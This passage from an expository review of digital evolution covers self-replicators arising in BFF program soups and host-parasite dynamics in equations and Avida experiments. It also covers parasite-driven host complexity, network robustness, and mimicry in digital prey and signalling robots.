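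All these replicators carry their own copying code, so they compete for space but are not parasites. The experiments show that a potential host can arise without a designer, but parasitism also requires a replicator that relies on the host's copying code.

### How much the interactions explain

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. In July 2026, a group that included two members of the earlier team offered a simpler explanation (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). Working in *BFF*, they built a detector that recognises a single replicator before it has spread. It runs a program next to random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and continues for five rounds. The program counts as a replicator if repeated trials consistently preserve at least 48 of its 64 bytes.

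With this detector, they compared the soup to a process that simply generates random programs and never lets them interact:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting BFF soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes in the proportions that BFF soups write | 1,700,000 |
| Half instructions, half other bytes | 450,000 |
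| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two heads exactly one program length apart, so a copy lands in the right position. Gradually mutating existing programs also worked. With one byte in 200 changed per round, this method needed 1.9 million programs when new bytes came from the last mixture in the table, but 950 million when all byte values were equally likely. Random search therefore beats interaction only with a well-chosen mixture of bytes, and the experimenters could choose one because they knew the language.

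The new results, like the old ones, indicate that replicators in the starting bytes cannot explain the takeovers. At one replicator per 29 million random programs, about one soup in 220 would contain a replicator at the start, yet takeovers occurred in 40 per cent of runs. Interaction also remains essential, since programs that never meet cannot spread. Knierim and colleagues tested this further by cancelling interactions that combined too many separately copied pieces of code. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits that allowed copying, but they no longer took over the soup.

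Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no replicators arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, or in a variant of it, even after billions of executions. When they planted a replicator, it often took over quickly. The shortest hand-written replicator takes 60 bytes in SUBLEQ, and the variant has one of 25 bytes. The length of the shortest replicator therefore seems to matter, but the team did not expect it to be the only factor.

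### Why hosts collapse in a well-mixed world

Models of early life often use a host that copies other molecules it meets. The usual example is an RNA molecule that can copy RNA. A parasite is a molecule that has lost this ability but that hosts still copy.

Let $x$ be the density of hosts and $y$ the density of parasites. Suppose that any two molecules are equally likely to meet, that hosts copy each other at rate $k$ and parasites at rate $k'$, and that both kinds decay at rate $d$:

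$$\dot{x} = kx^2 - dx \qquad\qquad \dot{y} = k'xy - dy$$

Dividing each equation by its own density gives the growth per molecule, which is $kx-d$ for hosts and $k'x-d$ for parasites. The difference between these is the growth rate of the log ratio of parasites to hosts:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{y}{x} = (k'-k)\,x$$

Decay cancels out. If parasites copy faster, because they are shorter, their number per host rises for as long as any hosts remain.

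*Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* (Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson, 2017) uses a version with limited room, in which both copying rates are multiplied by the fraction of room still free. This slows the change in the ratio but does not reverse it. Suppose $k=1$, $k'=2$ and $d=0.16$, and a parasite is half as long as a host and takes up half as much room, so the free fraction is $1-x-y/2$. Without parasites, hosts can hold steady at a density of 0.8, where each host's copying rate, $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, equals its loss rate. Below a density of 0.2, hosts meet too rarely to replace their losses and die out even without parasites.

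Starting with hosts at 0.8 and a few parasites, the equations give:

| Time | Hosts | Parasites | Parasites per host | Free room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 2.7 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 5.9 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 9.5 | 0.76 |

Hosts decline only slightly for the first 20 units of time. They fall below 0.2 at about time 45, and from then on removing every parasite would not save them. The parasites decline too, because only hosts can copy them. By time 60, three-quarters of the room is free, but neither hosts nor parasites can use it.

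This outcome does not depend on the particular numbers. *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* (Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues, 2018) proved that the model has no stable state in which hosts and parasites both persist. A weak parasite dies out, and a strong one destroys the hosts and then dies out too. Stable coexistence is still impossible if the parasite also harms hosts in additional ways. Coexistence becomes possible if parasites get their building materials from the host, so that crowding no longer directly limits their growth. Even then, if hosts and parasites decay equally fast, coexistence in the model requires the host to have some defence.

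### Why protected hosts lose their protection

Koonin and colleagues ask whether any host could be immune to parasites from the start. They divide a replicator's code into a part that produces the copying machinery and a part that the machinery recognises as something to copy. If the two parts can be separated, a mutant can lose some of the first and keep the second. Hosts will still copy the mutant, and they will copy it faster because it is shorter. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues saw RNA shrink this way in test-tube experiments beginning in the 1960s.

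A host could prevent this by making its entire code the recognition signal, so that a program with any deletion would not be copied. But checking the whole code takes more work than checking a short signal, with no benefit while there are no parasites. Variants with a looser check would arise and outcompete the strict ones, and parasites could then exploit it.

The same reasoning applies to defences that evolve later. In their equations, a defence of strength $e$ divides the parasite's copying rate by $1+e$ and the host's own by $1+\alpha e$, where $\alpha$ is the cost of defence. With equal decay rates, it keeps out a parasite that copies $q$ times as fast as the host only if

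$$\frac{1+e}{1+\alpha e} > q$$

For a parasite that copies twice as fast as the host and a defence penalty of $\alpha=0.1$, the defence must be stronger than 1.25, which slows the host's copying by 11 per cent. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 or more, no defence is strong enough. Once a defence has removed the parasites, hosts without it should copy faster and replace the defended ones. This last step is a verbal argument, because the equations contain only one type of host.

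The conclusion that parasites are inevitable therefore assumes that the two parts of the code are separable, that shorter code copies faster, that defence has some disadvantage for the host, and that small mutations can gradually loosen the recognition signal. Eric van Nimwegen, who reviewed the paper, accepted the general evolutionary argument but thought the language too definitive. He suggested that fully protected hosts might persist alongside imperfectly protected ones, whose parasites would keep the defence worthwhile. Koonin and colleagues replied that such a system would be highly complex and that they saw no evidence that it was plausible, but agreed that they had not proved inevitability mathematically.

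Van Nimwegen objected more strongly to a second argument, which derives the cost of defence from the minimum energy needed to erase information. Replicators dissipate energy whenever they copy themselves, he noted, and he saw no reason to think that evolution minimises this. The reply was that energy costs matter when resources are limited, but the revised paper replaced "thermodynamic" instability with "evolutionary" instability in its title and elsewhere. The case for recurring parasites doesn't depend on the physics, because it requires only that defence has some cost.

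### Space, compartments and recognition

The collapse in the worked example depends on every parasite being able to reach every host. When interactions are local, parasites that destroy nearby hosts have none left to exploit, while hosts elsewhere can grow into the empty space. Distance also slows any takeover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that a replicator takes over a well-mixed soup of $n$ programs in about $\log n$ epochs, but takes time proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ on a square grid, which gives different variants more opportunity to coexist.

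Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg showed in 1991 that space can protect a hypercycle, a ring of replicators in which each type helps to copy the next. According to *Hypercycle*, John Maynard Smith had objected that this help is altruistic, so selection favours parasites that accept it and give none. When Boerlijst and Hogeweg simulated the ring on a surface, the replicators formed rotating spirals. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* reports that if a parasite appeared after the spirals had formed, it moved to their outer edges and decayed there. A parasite placed exactly at the centre could kill a spiral, but neighbouring spirals then took over the space. *Attractors and Spatial Patterns in Hypercycles with Negative Interactions* (Boerlijst and Hogeweg, 1995) explains that selection in such a system can act on whole spirals and favour mutations that are clearly harmful to the individual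 replicator.

This protection has limits. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* (Takeuchi and Hogeweg, 2008) reports that the spirals do not form if the members of the ring differ too much, and that mutation makes the hypercycle unstable over time. Some other kinds of replicator produce irregular waves that withstand both mutation and parasites better. Parasites can also benefit the system as a whole. In the model in *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, they help create the spatial pattern that selects for hosts that copy more.

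Compartments limit parasites by making their survival depend on the hosts they live with. If replicators are enclosed in cells that need enough useful genes to grow, a cell full of parasites grows slowly and leaves few descendants. Chance also produces parasite-free cells. If a dividing cell contains two parasites and each goes to either daughter at random, one daughter gets none half the time. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* tested this with parasites that copied 50 per cent faster than useful genes and made up a quarter of all genes at the start. Their share began to fall in the second generation of cells, and they had almost disappeared after about 16 generations.

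Hosts can also evolve to recognise their own kind. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) used Stringmol, a system of short programs that copy other programs symbol by symbol. Earlier Stringmol experiments had quickly ended in extinction, according to *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites* (Spirov, 2023). Hickinbotham and colleagues placed the programs in a space and started with a hand-written replicator. Shorter parasites appeared almost at once, and many runs still died out early. In runs that lasted long enough for waves of hosts and parasites to form, the hosts evolved shorter code, ways to distinguish copies of themselves from parasites, and slower copying, which reduced the parasites' speed advantage.

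Some hosts suppressed parasites so well that parasites became rare. These hosts then lost their defences and became simpler, and new parasites appeared. Koonin and colleagues had predicted this instability, and here it appeared in a system where defended and undefended hosts could compete. The new parasites came from mutated hosts, not from surviving parasites, so eliminating every parasite would have helped only temporarily.

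### What a world must allow

In the equations, parasites gain on hosts only if hosts copy them and copying a parasite is quicker than copying a host. That speed advantage has to come from not providing the copying service.

Whether a parasite can use a host's copying code depends on the interaction rules and on how the host copies itself. In Tierra, a program that lost its copying code could run a neighbour's. In BFF, the replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues illustrate writes its own code over its partner, whatever the partner contains, so a program that had only lost its copying loop would gain nothing from meeting it. Mutation could still produce a parasite in another way.

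Closing off access completely can prevent reproduction as well as parasitism. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) constructs a world that can carry out any computation but cannot sustain self-replication beyond trivial copying. Its computing units halt whenever they come close to one another or enter territory that another unit has marked. Because no unit can pass information to another, a parasite has nothing to exploit, but hosts cannot arise either.

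The saving determines whether selection favours the parasites that mutation produces. If parasites and hosts copy at the same rate, selection leaves their ratio unchanged, and parasites accumulate only as fast as mutation adds them. If parasites copy more slowly, selection removes them even though hosts continue to serve them. In Tierra, allotting processor time by program length removes the saving.

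## Avida: parasites and the growth of complexity

Ray studied how parasites affect diversity by comparing one run that had a parasite with one that did not. Avida allows the same comparison with dozens of runs of each kind, but researchers write the first parasite themselves and release copies of it into a host population at a chosen moment. The experiments can therefore show how parasites affect a population once introduced, but not that parasitism arises by itself, as it did in Tierra.

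### Separate memory and shared functions

Every Avida organism has its own virtual processor and memory, so it cannot live by running a neighbour's code, as Ray's parasites did. Organisms affect each other only in ways the experimenter has set up. For example, they draw on the same resources, and their offspring overwrite whatever occupies the cells they land in.

To obtain resources, an organism reads random binary numbers from its surroundings and outputs the result of applying a logic function to them. The language has only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and gives 1 everywhere else. A program that feeds the same number into NAND twice computes NOT, which flips every digit. Applying NOT to the result of a NAND gives AND. Programs can build every other function in the same way, so the smallest number of NAND operations a function requires is an objective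 measure of its complexity:

| NAND operations required | Functions |
|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND |
| 2 | AND, ORN |
| 3 | OR, ANDN |
| 4 | NOR, XOR |
| 5 | EQU |

EQU gives 1 wherever its two inputs agree, so 1100 and 1010 produce 1001. The shortest program that performs it has nearly 20 instructions, which must work together precisely. In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues found that EQU evolved in 23 of 50 Avida populations when programs also received extra processor time for performing the eight simpler functions, with more time for harder ones. The most complex functions emerged only when simpler ones were rewarded too, because programs could then accumulate the building blocks.

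Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, asked whether parasites could have the same effect as those graded rewards. In their world, all nine functions draw on a single resource and are rewarded equally. A host needs to perform only one of them to reproduce.

The parasites follow the design in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity* (Zaman, Devangam and Ofria, 2011). Each parasite sends its copies to random cells, where a copy infects the occupant if the two share a function and the occupant has no parasite already. The parasite earns no resources from its functions, which only let it infect hosts. The shared-function requirement is modeled on bacteria, whose surface receptors take in nutrients but also give viruses a place to attach.

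Once inside, the parasite takes 80 per cent of the host's processor time. Avida measures time in updates, each long enough for organisms to execute 30 instructions on average. The original host needs 63 updates to reproduce. With only the remaining fifth of its processor time, it would need about 315. The original parasite copies itself every 23 updates.

Hosts have few ways to resist. They have no instructions for creating extra processes, so they cannot block infection by filling the parasite's place themselves. Researchers typically also give parasites memory spaces entirely separate from the host's, so that memory use does not affect the contest (Zaman 2014, *Host-Symbiont Coevolution in Digital and Microbial Systems*). Hosts can still change their functions, but they cannot give up all of them because they need one to reproduce.

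### Fifty runs with parasites and fifty without

Each run in the 2014 experiments started with one host that could perform only NOT, and lasted 500,000 updates, or nearly 8,000 generations at that host's rate of reproduction. In half the runs, Zaman and colleagues added 400 parasites after 2,000 updates, and these could also perform only NOT. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. The average complexity of the hardest function each host could perform also rose faster and much further with parasites. The parasites died out in 12 runs, and in 11 of these the hosts had already evolved XOR or EQU.

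Complexity also increased a little without parasites, even though harder functions brought no extra resources and could slow reproduction. Stephen Jay Gould's "drunkard's walk" explains why. A drunkard who staggers at random out of a pub eventually reaches the kerb, because the pub wall stops him from going the other way. The first hosts already had one of the two simplest functions, and a mutant with no function could not reproduce, so random change from that starting point could only keep complexity the same or raise it.

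### Why an arms race is not enough

Zaman and colleagues rejected an escalating arms race as a sufficient explanation for the much larger rise in complexity with parasites. Escalation would follow if harder functions protected hosts against all parasites with easier ones, but no function in Avida does this. A host that performs only EQU is safe from a parasite that performs only NOT, and a host that performs only NOT is safe from a parasite that performs only EQU. Under this rule, the two populations could alternate between NOT and NAND forever, much as opponents in some program contests go round in cycles.

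The need to escape from NOT does not explain the rise in complexity either, because the first new function to evolve was nearly always NAND, which is just as simple. The average complexity of the first new function across the runs was 1.10.

The team's explanation is that parasites retain a "memory" of earlier hosts. Several types of host are usually present at once, so a parasite that performs several functions can infect more of them. Parasites in the experiment often performed four or five functions. Most hosts performed only one, since one was enough to reproduce and each additional function would have exposed them to more parasites. Suppose the hosts abandon NOT for NAND and later NAND for AND, while the parasites add each new function without losing the old ones. Returning to NOT would not protect the hosts, so they need a function the parasites have not acquired. If the parasites perform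 the four simplest functions, the easiest one left requires three NAND operations.

To test this, the team measured, for each function, what share of the parasites in each population would fail to infect a host that performed only that function. As the runs went on, the safest functions shifted from simple ones toward complex ones. Kumawat and Zaman, in *Architecture of the Genotype-Phenotype Map and the Coevolution of Complexity*, likewise describe parasites as restricting regions of the space of possible genomes by making some kinds of host less likely to survive.

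A "challenge" treatment kept the alternation of defence and counter-defence but removed the populations. The team generated mutants of a single host until one resisted the parasite, then generated mutants of the parasite until one could infect the new host, and repeated this for up to 50 rounds. In the 56 experiments that completed all the rounds, hosts ended up no more complex than hosts that had evolved without parasites. Alternating defence and counter-defence is therefore not enough by itself to explain the added complexity. The result is weaker evidence that memory is the missing factor, because working with one host and one parasite at a time also removes competition among hosts and any advantage of being rare.

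### Removing, freezing and replaying the parasites

The "cured" treatment removed all parasites halfway through. Hosts ended up much less complex than in runs where parasites stayed, but still more complex than in populations that had never had any. Hosts therefore need continued pressure from parasites to keep much of the complexity they gain.

The "frozen" treatment tested whether a diverse set of parasites is enough to make hosts more complex, even if the parasites can't evolve. The team took the mix of parasites from the halfway point of an earlier run and released it into a new host population. Each newborn parasite received a random genome from that mix, so the parasites could change in number but not adapt. Hosts became more complex than they did without parasites, but less complex than with parasites that evolved alongside them. A host that finds a function the frozen parasites lack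 can keep it indefinitely.

The "replay" treatment tested whether hosts need parasites that change. The team changed the mix of parasites every 1,000 updates to match the history of an earlier run, so these parasites had adapted to different hosts. The hosts again ended up between the other two levels.

Thirty host populations drove the replayed parasites extinct, including the 12 whose parasites had also died out in the original runs. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from runs that had no parasites left. But extinction can't be the main reason for the shortfall in the frozen treatment, where parasites died out in only 3 of 49 runs. These results suggest that diverse parasites are enough to raise host complexity above the parasite-free level, but that the highest complexity requires parasites that respond to the current hosts.

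The team also started runs with hosts and parasites that performed only EQU. Complexity fell quickly at first, because hosts could escape parasites by switching to simpler functions. In all but one population, hosts that performed only the simplest functions made up more than 10 per cent for a time. Once parasites had evolved to perform those functions too, average complexity levelled off at about the same height as in the runs that had started with NOT, well above the level without parasites. Parasites in Avida therefore push hosts toward whatever functions the parasites currently lack, which can lower complexity as well as raise it. Those functions tend to be complex only after the simple ones have been used.

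### Hosts that switch function in one mutation

A host with one function cannot easily escape parasites that target that function. If it gains a second function first, the parasites can still enter through the old one, and if it loses the old function first, it cannot reproduce. The safest change is a single mutation that replaces one function with another.

Zaman and colleagues took the most common host genome from the end of every run and tested every possible single-instruction mutation. Mutations that changed which functions a host performed, but not how many, were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in those that had evolved without them. Since this might have been a side effect of performing harder functions, the team also compared pairs of genomes, one from each treatment, that performed identical functions. The hosts that had evolved with parasites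 still had more of these mutations, although the mutations were less common in both groups than in the first comparison.

A genome that is easy to change in this way helps a host's descendants, because some of them will escape the next parasite, but it doesn't help the host itself. Lineages with such genomes are therefore more likely to survive, and the population becomes better at evolving, even though selection never acts on that ability directly. Zaman and colleagues compare these genomes to the "contingency loci" of disease-causing bacteria, stretches of DNA that mutate unusually often.

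### How parasites preserve host types

The memory explanation depends on several host types existing at once, and the 2011 experiments by Zaman and colleagues show that parasites help to keep them there. The team classified hosts by which of the nine functions they performed, which gives 512 possible types, and measured diversity with the Shannon index:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of hosts of type $i$. If $n$ types are equally common, $H$ is $\ln n$. Parasites raised $H$ by about 1.78, equivalent to multiplying the number of equally common types by about six.

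In a second comparison, the team switched off mutation halfway through the runs and let the populations settle. Parasites still raised $H$ by 1.15, equivalent to about three times as many types. Ray's parasite had preserved existing types in a single run without mutation, and this comparison showed the same effect across about forty populations with parasites and fifty without. The effect requires parasites to multiply on whichever hosts are common, but neither side has to keep evolving.

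An account from the BEACON Center for the Study of Evolution in Action points to frequency dependence, in which parasites adapt to the common host types, so rare types do better. The 2011 paper also offers a second possible mechanism, in which resistance slows hosts down and helps them only while parasites are plentiful. The experiments did not distinguish between the two mechanisms.

Old host lineages also survived longer in runs with parasites. In the 2014 experiments, the most recent common ancestor of the hosts alive at the end typically lived 3 per cent of the way through a run with parasites, compared with 70 per cent without them. In the runs without parasites, then, one lineage had replaced all the others fairly late.

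### Networks of hosts and parasites

Researchers can draw these communities as networks, with a line from each parasite type to every host type it can infect. Zaman's thesis reports that the networks in Avida are commonly nested, meaning that a more general parasite can infect most of the hosts that a specialised one can. Real host-parasite communities are often nested too. Some nesting appears in any network that grows by adding types and links one at a time, but the Avida networks were significantly more nested than this process alone would produce.

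Strona and Lafferty (2016), in *Environmental change makes robust ecological networks fragile*, used Avida to study what happens to host-parasite networks when hosts disappear. They evolved 100 communities under randomly chosen settings. To find the most vulnerable hosts, they stopped mutation and recorded the order in which host types died out. Vulnerable hosts had few parasites, most of them generalists, while specialised parasites lived mainly on hosts that tended to last.

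Strona and Lafferty next removed hosts one at a time and counted the parasite types that still had a host. They plotted the surviving share of parasite types against the surviving share of hosts and used the area under the curve to measure robustness. The area is 0.5 if parasites disappear in step with hosts, and close to 1 if nearly all of them last until the final host. When they removed hosts in order of vulnerability, robustness was close to the highest that any order could give. It was clearly lower when they removed hosts in random order to simulate environmental change. The longer a community had evolved under stable conditions, the less robust it was to random losses.

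The comparison is limited because random removal is a crude model of environmental change and, with mutation off, the parasites could not adapt to new hosts. But records of 1,696 fish species and 7,555 parasites gave a similar result. The parasites' network was more robust when fish disappeared in order of their natural vulnerability than in order of present-day extinction risk.

A community can also face a parasite from its own past. Strona, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, saved one parasite from an early stage of each Avida run, replayed the run, and released the old parasite into the later community. Across 748 such invasions, 3.1 per cent of the old parasites left descendants that lasted at least 50,000 updates, against 5.4 per cent of the parasite lineages already present. On average, those that lasted made up more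 than half of the parasites in their community. Old parasites tended to last longer if they performed many functions, and complex ones, and to disappear sooner if they came from a more distant past.

Most invasions hardly affected the number of host types, but about 1 per cent changed it substantially, with losses of up to 32 per cent. When Strona and colleagues ran pairs of communities without any invasion, the largest loss by chance was 11.4 per cent. They could not predict the damage well from the features of the invader or the community. Their best model explained 12 per cent of the variation in whether diversity rose or fell and by how much.

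### How much depends on the 80 per cent

The share of processor time that parasites take determines whether the host and parasite populations are stable. In the 2011 experiments, parasites that took all of it killed their hosts, and both populations repeatedly boomed and crashed, like predators and prey. At 50 per cent, both settled down. These tests tracked population sizes rather than host complexity. All the 2014 treatments with parasites used 80 per cent, so they don't show how far complexity would rise with milder parasites. The network results do not depend on the 80 per cent figure, because Strona and Lafferty started with parasites that took everything and let the share evolve.

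The best evidence on how the severity of harm affects complexity comes from a different system, Symbulation. *Saved by the Symbiont* (Johnson, Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) gave every function the same reward and exposed hosts to periodic stress. During stress, a parasite with the same function as its host could kill it and produce eight offspring without using any resources. When stress came every 25 time steps and such parasites killed half or all of their hosts, hosts evolved NOR, XOR and EQU significantly more often than with parasites that did no extra harm. When stress came every 200 steps, only parasites that always killed had a clear effect, and only on NOR. The three functions never evolved in control runs where hosts died at similar rates but at random. This suggests that deaths alone do not produce complexity, and mild parasites may not either.

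Organisms in Symbulation could perform only one function in their lifetime, so no parasite could accumulate old functions as Avida's generalists did. Hosts still evolved EQU, but several populations switched back and forth between complex and simple functions. Complex functions can evidently appear even when individual parasites don't retain old functions. The switching fits the view that such retention helps prevent a return to simple functions, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

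Johnson and colleagues also reversed the effect of a match, so that a partner with the same function protected its host from stress. When stress was severe or frequent, hosts evolved complex functions less often than in the random-death controls, even though these functions now brought larger rewards. Matching can therefore limit the evolution of complexity when it benefits hosts.

### How much depends on the infection rule

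The memory effect depends on the rule that a parasite can infect any host with which it shares at least one function. Avida offers other rules, which would probably lead to different outcomes. If parasites could infect any host regardless of function, hosts could not escape by changing functions. If a parasite had to perform exactly the same functions as its host, keeping old functions would not let it infect more kinds of host. If it had to perform all of its host's functions and at least one more, hosts would gain protection with every function they added, and a host with all nine would be immune. This last rule builds in the kind of escalation that Zaman and colleagues ruled out for their own experiments.

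Real organisms can have defences that work against many enemies at once. In *High parasite diversity accelerates host adaptation and diversification*, Betts, Gray and colleagues evolved a bacterium together with different numbers of virus types. More diverse viruses made the bacteria evolve faster and shifted coevolution from fluctuation to a mainly one-directional arms race, in which mutations that gave general resistance spread through the population. Parasite diversity drove lasting change in both systems, but the bacteria had a general defence, which Avida's matching rule makes impossible for its hosts.

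*Ecological Opportunity and Necessity* (Acosta and Zaman, 2022) kept the matching rule and the 80 per cent figure but varied the environment. It divided a fixed total supply into 1, 4, 10 or 20 separate resources and allowed between 4 and 20 functions. Parasites increased host diversity with one resource, made no difference with four, and reduced it with 10 or 20. The effect on diversity in the 2011 experiments therefore depends partly on the use of a single resource, because hosts without parasites then gain little by diversifying.

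The effect on complexity was more consistent. Acosta and Zaman ranked the difficulty of functions by how rarely they evolved, because they did not know the minimum number of NAND operations for all 20. By that measure, hosts with parasites performed harder functions on average at every number of resources, although the gap narrowed as resources became more varied.

A separate model produces a similar result without Avida's infection rule. In *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (2023), hosts are strings of bits that try to predict their environment, and parasites try to predict the hosts. Pressure to escape prediction made the hosts more complex, despite the burden of maintaining that complexity, and the parasites became more complex in turn. This coevolution could proceed steadily or in bursts, or end in ecological collapse.

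## Mimicry and false signals: digital prey and foraging robots

An Avida parasite can't infect a host unless the two share a function. A mimic only has to look like something a third party already avoids or approaches, and it can benefit without touching the organism it resembles.

Mimics exploit signals. *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* (Kikuchi and Pfennig, 2013) defines a signal in the standard way, as an act or structure that changes another organism's behaviour, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver evolved to respond. A cue also carries information but did not evolve to do so, like the rustling that reveals a mouse to an owl. Once receivers respond to a signal without checking the quality behind it, any sender that displays it gets the same response. Malicious software packages that imitate trusted ones rely on this. In Batesian mimicry,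 a harmless species copies the warning signal of a harmful one, called the model.

### How many mimics a warning can protect

Suppose a predator meets prey that all carry the same warning, and a share $m$ of them are harmless mimics that it cannot tell from the models. Eating a mimic gains it $b$, attacking a model costs it $c$, and leaving the prey alone gains and costs nothing. The average payoff from an attack is

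$$mb-(1-m)c$$

which is positive only if

$$m>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

With $b=1$ and $c=4$, the limit is 80 per cent. A predator loses 0.5 per attack on average if 70 per cent of the prey are mimics, and gains 0.5 if 90 per cent are. A very harmful model can therefore protect several times its own number of mimics. Mimicry is frequency-dependent because predators do better by ignoring the warning once mimics pass the limit, and the models then lose their protection too.

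The limit rises if the predator could use the same time to gain $a$ from other food. Attacking is then worthwhile only when $m$ exceeds $(a+c)/(b+c)$, which is 90 per cent when $a=0.5$.

The same reasoning shows why mimics need not be exact copies. When appearances vary, a predator should attack prey of a given appearance only if that appearance is more common among mimics than among models by a factor of at least

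$$\frac{(1-m)\,c}{m\,b}$$

If half the prey are mimics and the payoffs stay the same, the factor is 4. A mimic can look noticeably different from a typical model and still be too risky to attack.

In *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, Pike and Burman (2023) had 30 people choose whether to "attack" patterned rectangles on a screen. Participants gained a point for attacking a mimic and lost one for attacking a model. Attacking a model also gave some of them a mild electric shock and the others only a vibration. The models' pixels were about half blue, while the mimics' ranged from 20 to 80 per cent blue. The mimics spared by participants who risked a shock were about 5.6 percentage points further from the models' colouring than those spared by the others.

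Receivers may also ignore the best evidence. Kikuchi, Dornhaus and colleagues (2019), in *Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity*, had students hunt virtual prey that differed in colour and shape. One of these traits always separated good prey from bad, and the other did so 78 per cent of the time. When the reliable trait had only two forms, the students used it almost exclusively. When it had eight, they relied more on the unreliable trait. A bad catch lost twice what a good one gained, so by the formula, attacking is better only when more than two-thirds of the prey are good to eat. Only 22 per cent of the prey with the unreliable trait's warning form were good, so avoiding them all was better than attacking them all. In a varied community, then, a mimic may need to copy only one conspicuous trait.

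### Digital prey that look poisonous

These calculations assume that the predator already knows the odds. *From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) used Avida to test whether predators would evolve to heed a warning, and whether prey would then evolve to fake it.

Prey gathered resources on a grid of 251 by 251 cells and needed 10 units to reproduce. The system randomly assigned half of newborns to a poisonous class, a quarter to a safe class, and a quarter to a class of potential mimics, which were also safe to eat. Other organisms could see an individual's class. A potential mimic could change the class it displayed only if it had acquired the necessary instruction by mutation. That instruction did nothing in the other two classes.

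Predators evolved from prey that acquired an attack instruction, which by default struck any prey in the cell ahead. Further mutations could add a modifier that restricted the attack to prey displaying one class, allowing predators to discriminate. A predator gained 25 per cent of what a safe prey or mimic had gathered, but lost some of its own resources when it attacked poisonous prey. The team tested nine poison levels from 0.01 to 1, with 30 runs of about 4,200 generations at each level.

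The team counted predators as having evolved to avoid poisonous prey if that prey class ended a run with at least 800 of its maximum 1,000 members. This seldom happened at poison levels below 0.2, but it happened in nearly all runs above 0.2 and in every run at 0.4 or higher.

Potential mimics evolved to change their appearance in all populations, but what they displayed depended on the predators. They showed no clear preference at poison levels of 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.3 and 0.4 they clearly favoured the poisonous appearance and survived better than the safe prey that could not change theirs. This comparison is good evidence that the false warning spread because predators responded to it. Some potential mimics still displayed other classes, and the proportions levelled off, which Lehmann and colleagues attribute to frequency dependence.

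Mimicry weakened the honest warning but did not destroy it. At high poison levels, predators still avoided anything that looked poisonous, and the poisonous class stayed near its maximum. When the team prevented mimicry, predators evolved to heed the warning at lower poison levels.

The experimental design helps to explain why the warning survived. Each class could have at most 1,000 members, so while the poisonous class was full, mimics could make up no more than half of the prey that looked poisonous. According to the paper's methods section, the penalty is the poison level times what the prey had gathered. For each unit the prey had gathered, that makes $b$ equal to 0.25 and $c$ equal to the poison level, which gives these limits:

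| Poison level | Share of mimics above which attacking pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 62% |

Above a poison level of 0.25, mimics could not become common enough to make the warning worth ignoring. Behaviour changed close to that level. The match is only rough, because a worked example in the same paper deducts the penalty from the predator's own store, which would mean a larger penalty for well-fed predators. The formula also implies that the critical level depends on how much predators gain from each meal. The level did change when the team set the gain at 10 or 50 per cent, although at 10 per cent only 92 of 270 populations had enough predators to analyse.

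The design also prevented the poisonous prey from responding. They could not change their appearance, and because the system assigned classes at birth, a poisonous prey could have offspring that were mimics. Franks, Ruxton and Sherratt modelled a world without this restriction and found that unprofitable prey evolve to distinguish themselves from profitable ones. Such a race would probably favour the mimics. As Kikuchi and Pfennig explain, a mimic usually gains by resembling the model more closely, while the first models with a new appearance lose the protection of the old one.

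In further runs, predators saw a mimic's chosen display only 10 per cent of the time and its true class otherwise. At poison levels of 0.3 and above, the share of mimics that displayed the poisonous appearance fell to between 29 and 41 per cent of the share with perfect displays. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that even very imperfect mimicry can evolve gradually, but these ratios do not show how many mimics would have displayed the poisonous appearance by chance, without any benefit.

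### Robots with blue lights

In Avida, the experimenters decided what each display meant. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues instead gave simulated robots a light with no fixed meaning and let evolution determine how they used it.

Ten robots at a time searched a three-by-three-metre arena that contained a food source and a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only once it was on the coloured paper underneath. Over ten one-minute trials, each robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost one for every twentieth at the poison. It could also turn on a blue light without directly losing points. But only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so attracting others to the food could reduce a robot's own score.

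A simple neural network controlled each robot. It had ten inputs, for the colours in four directions and for contact with food or poison. These fed directly into three outputs, one for each of the robot's tracks and one for its light. The genome set the strengths of the 30 connections, which were random at the start.

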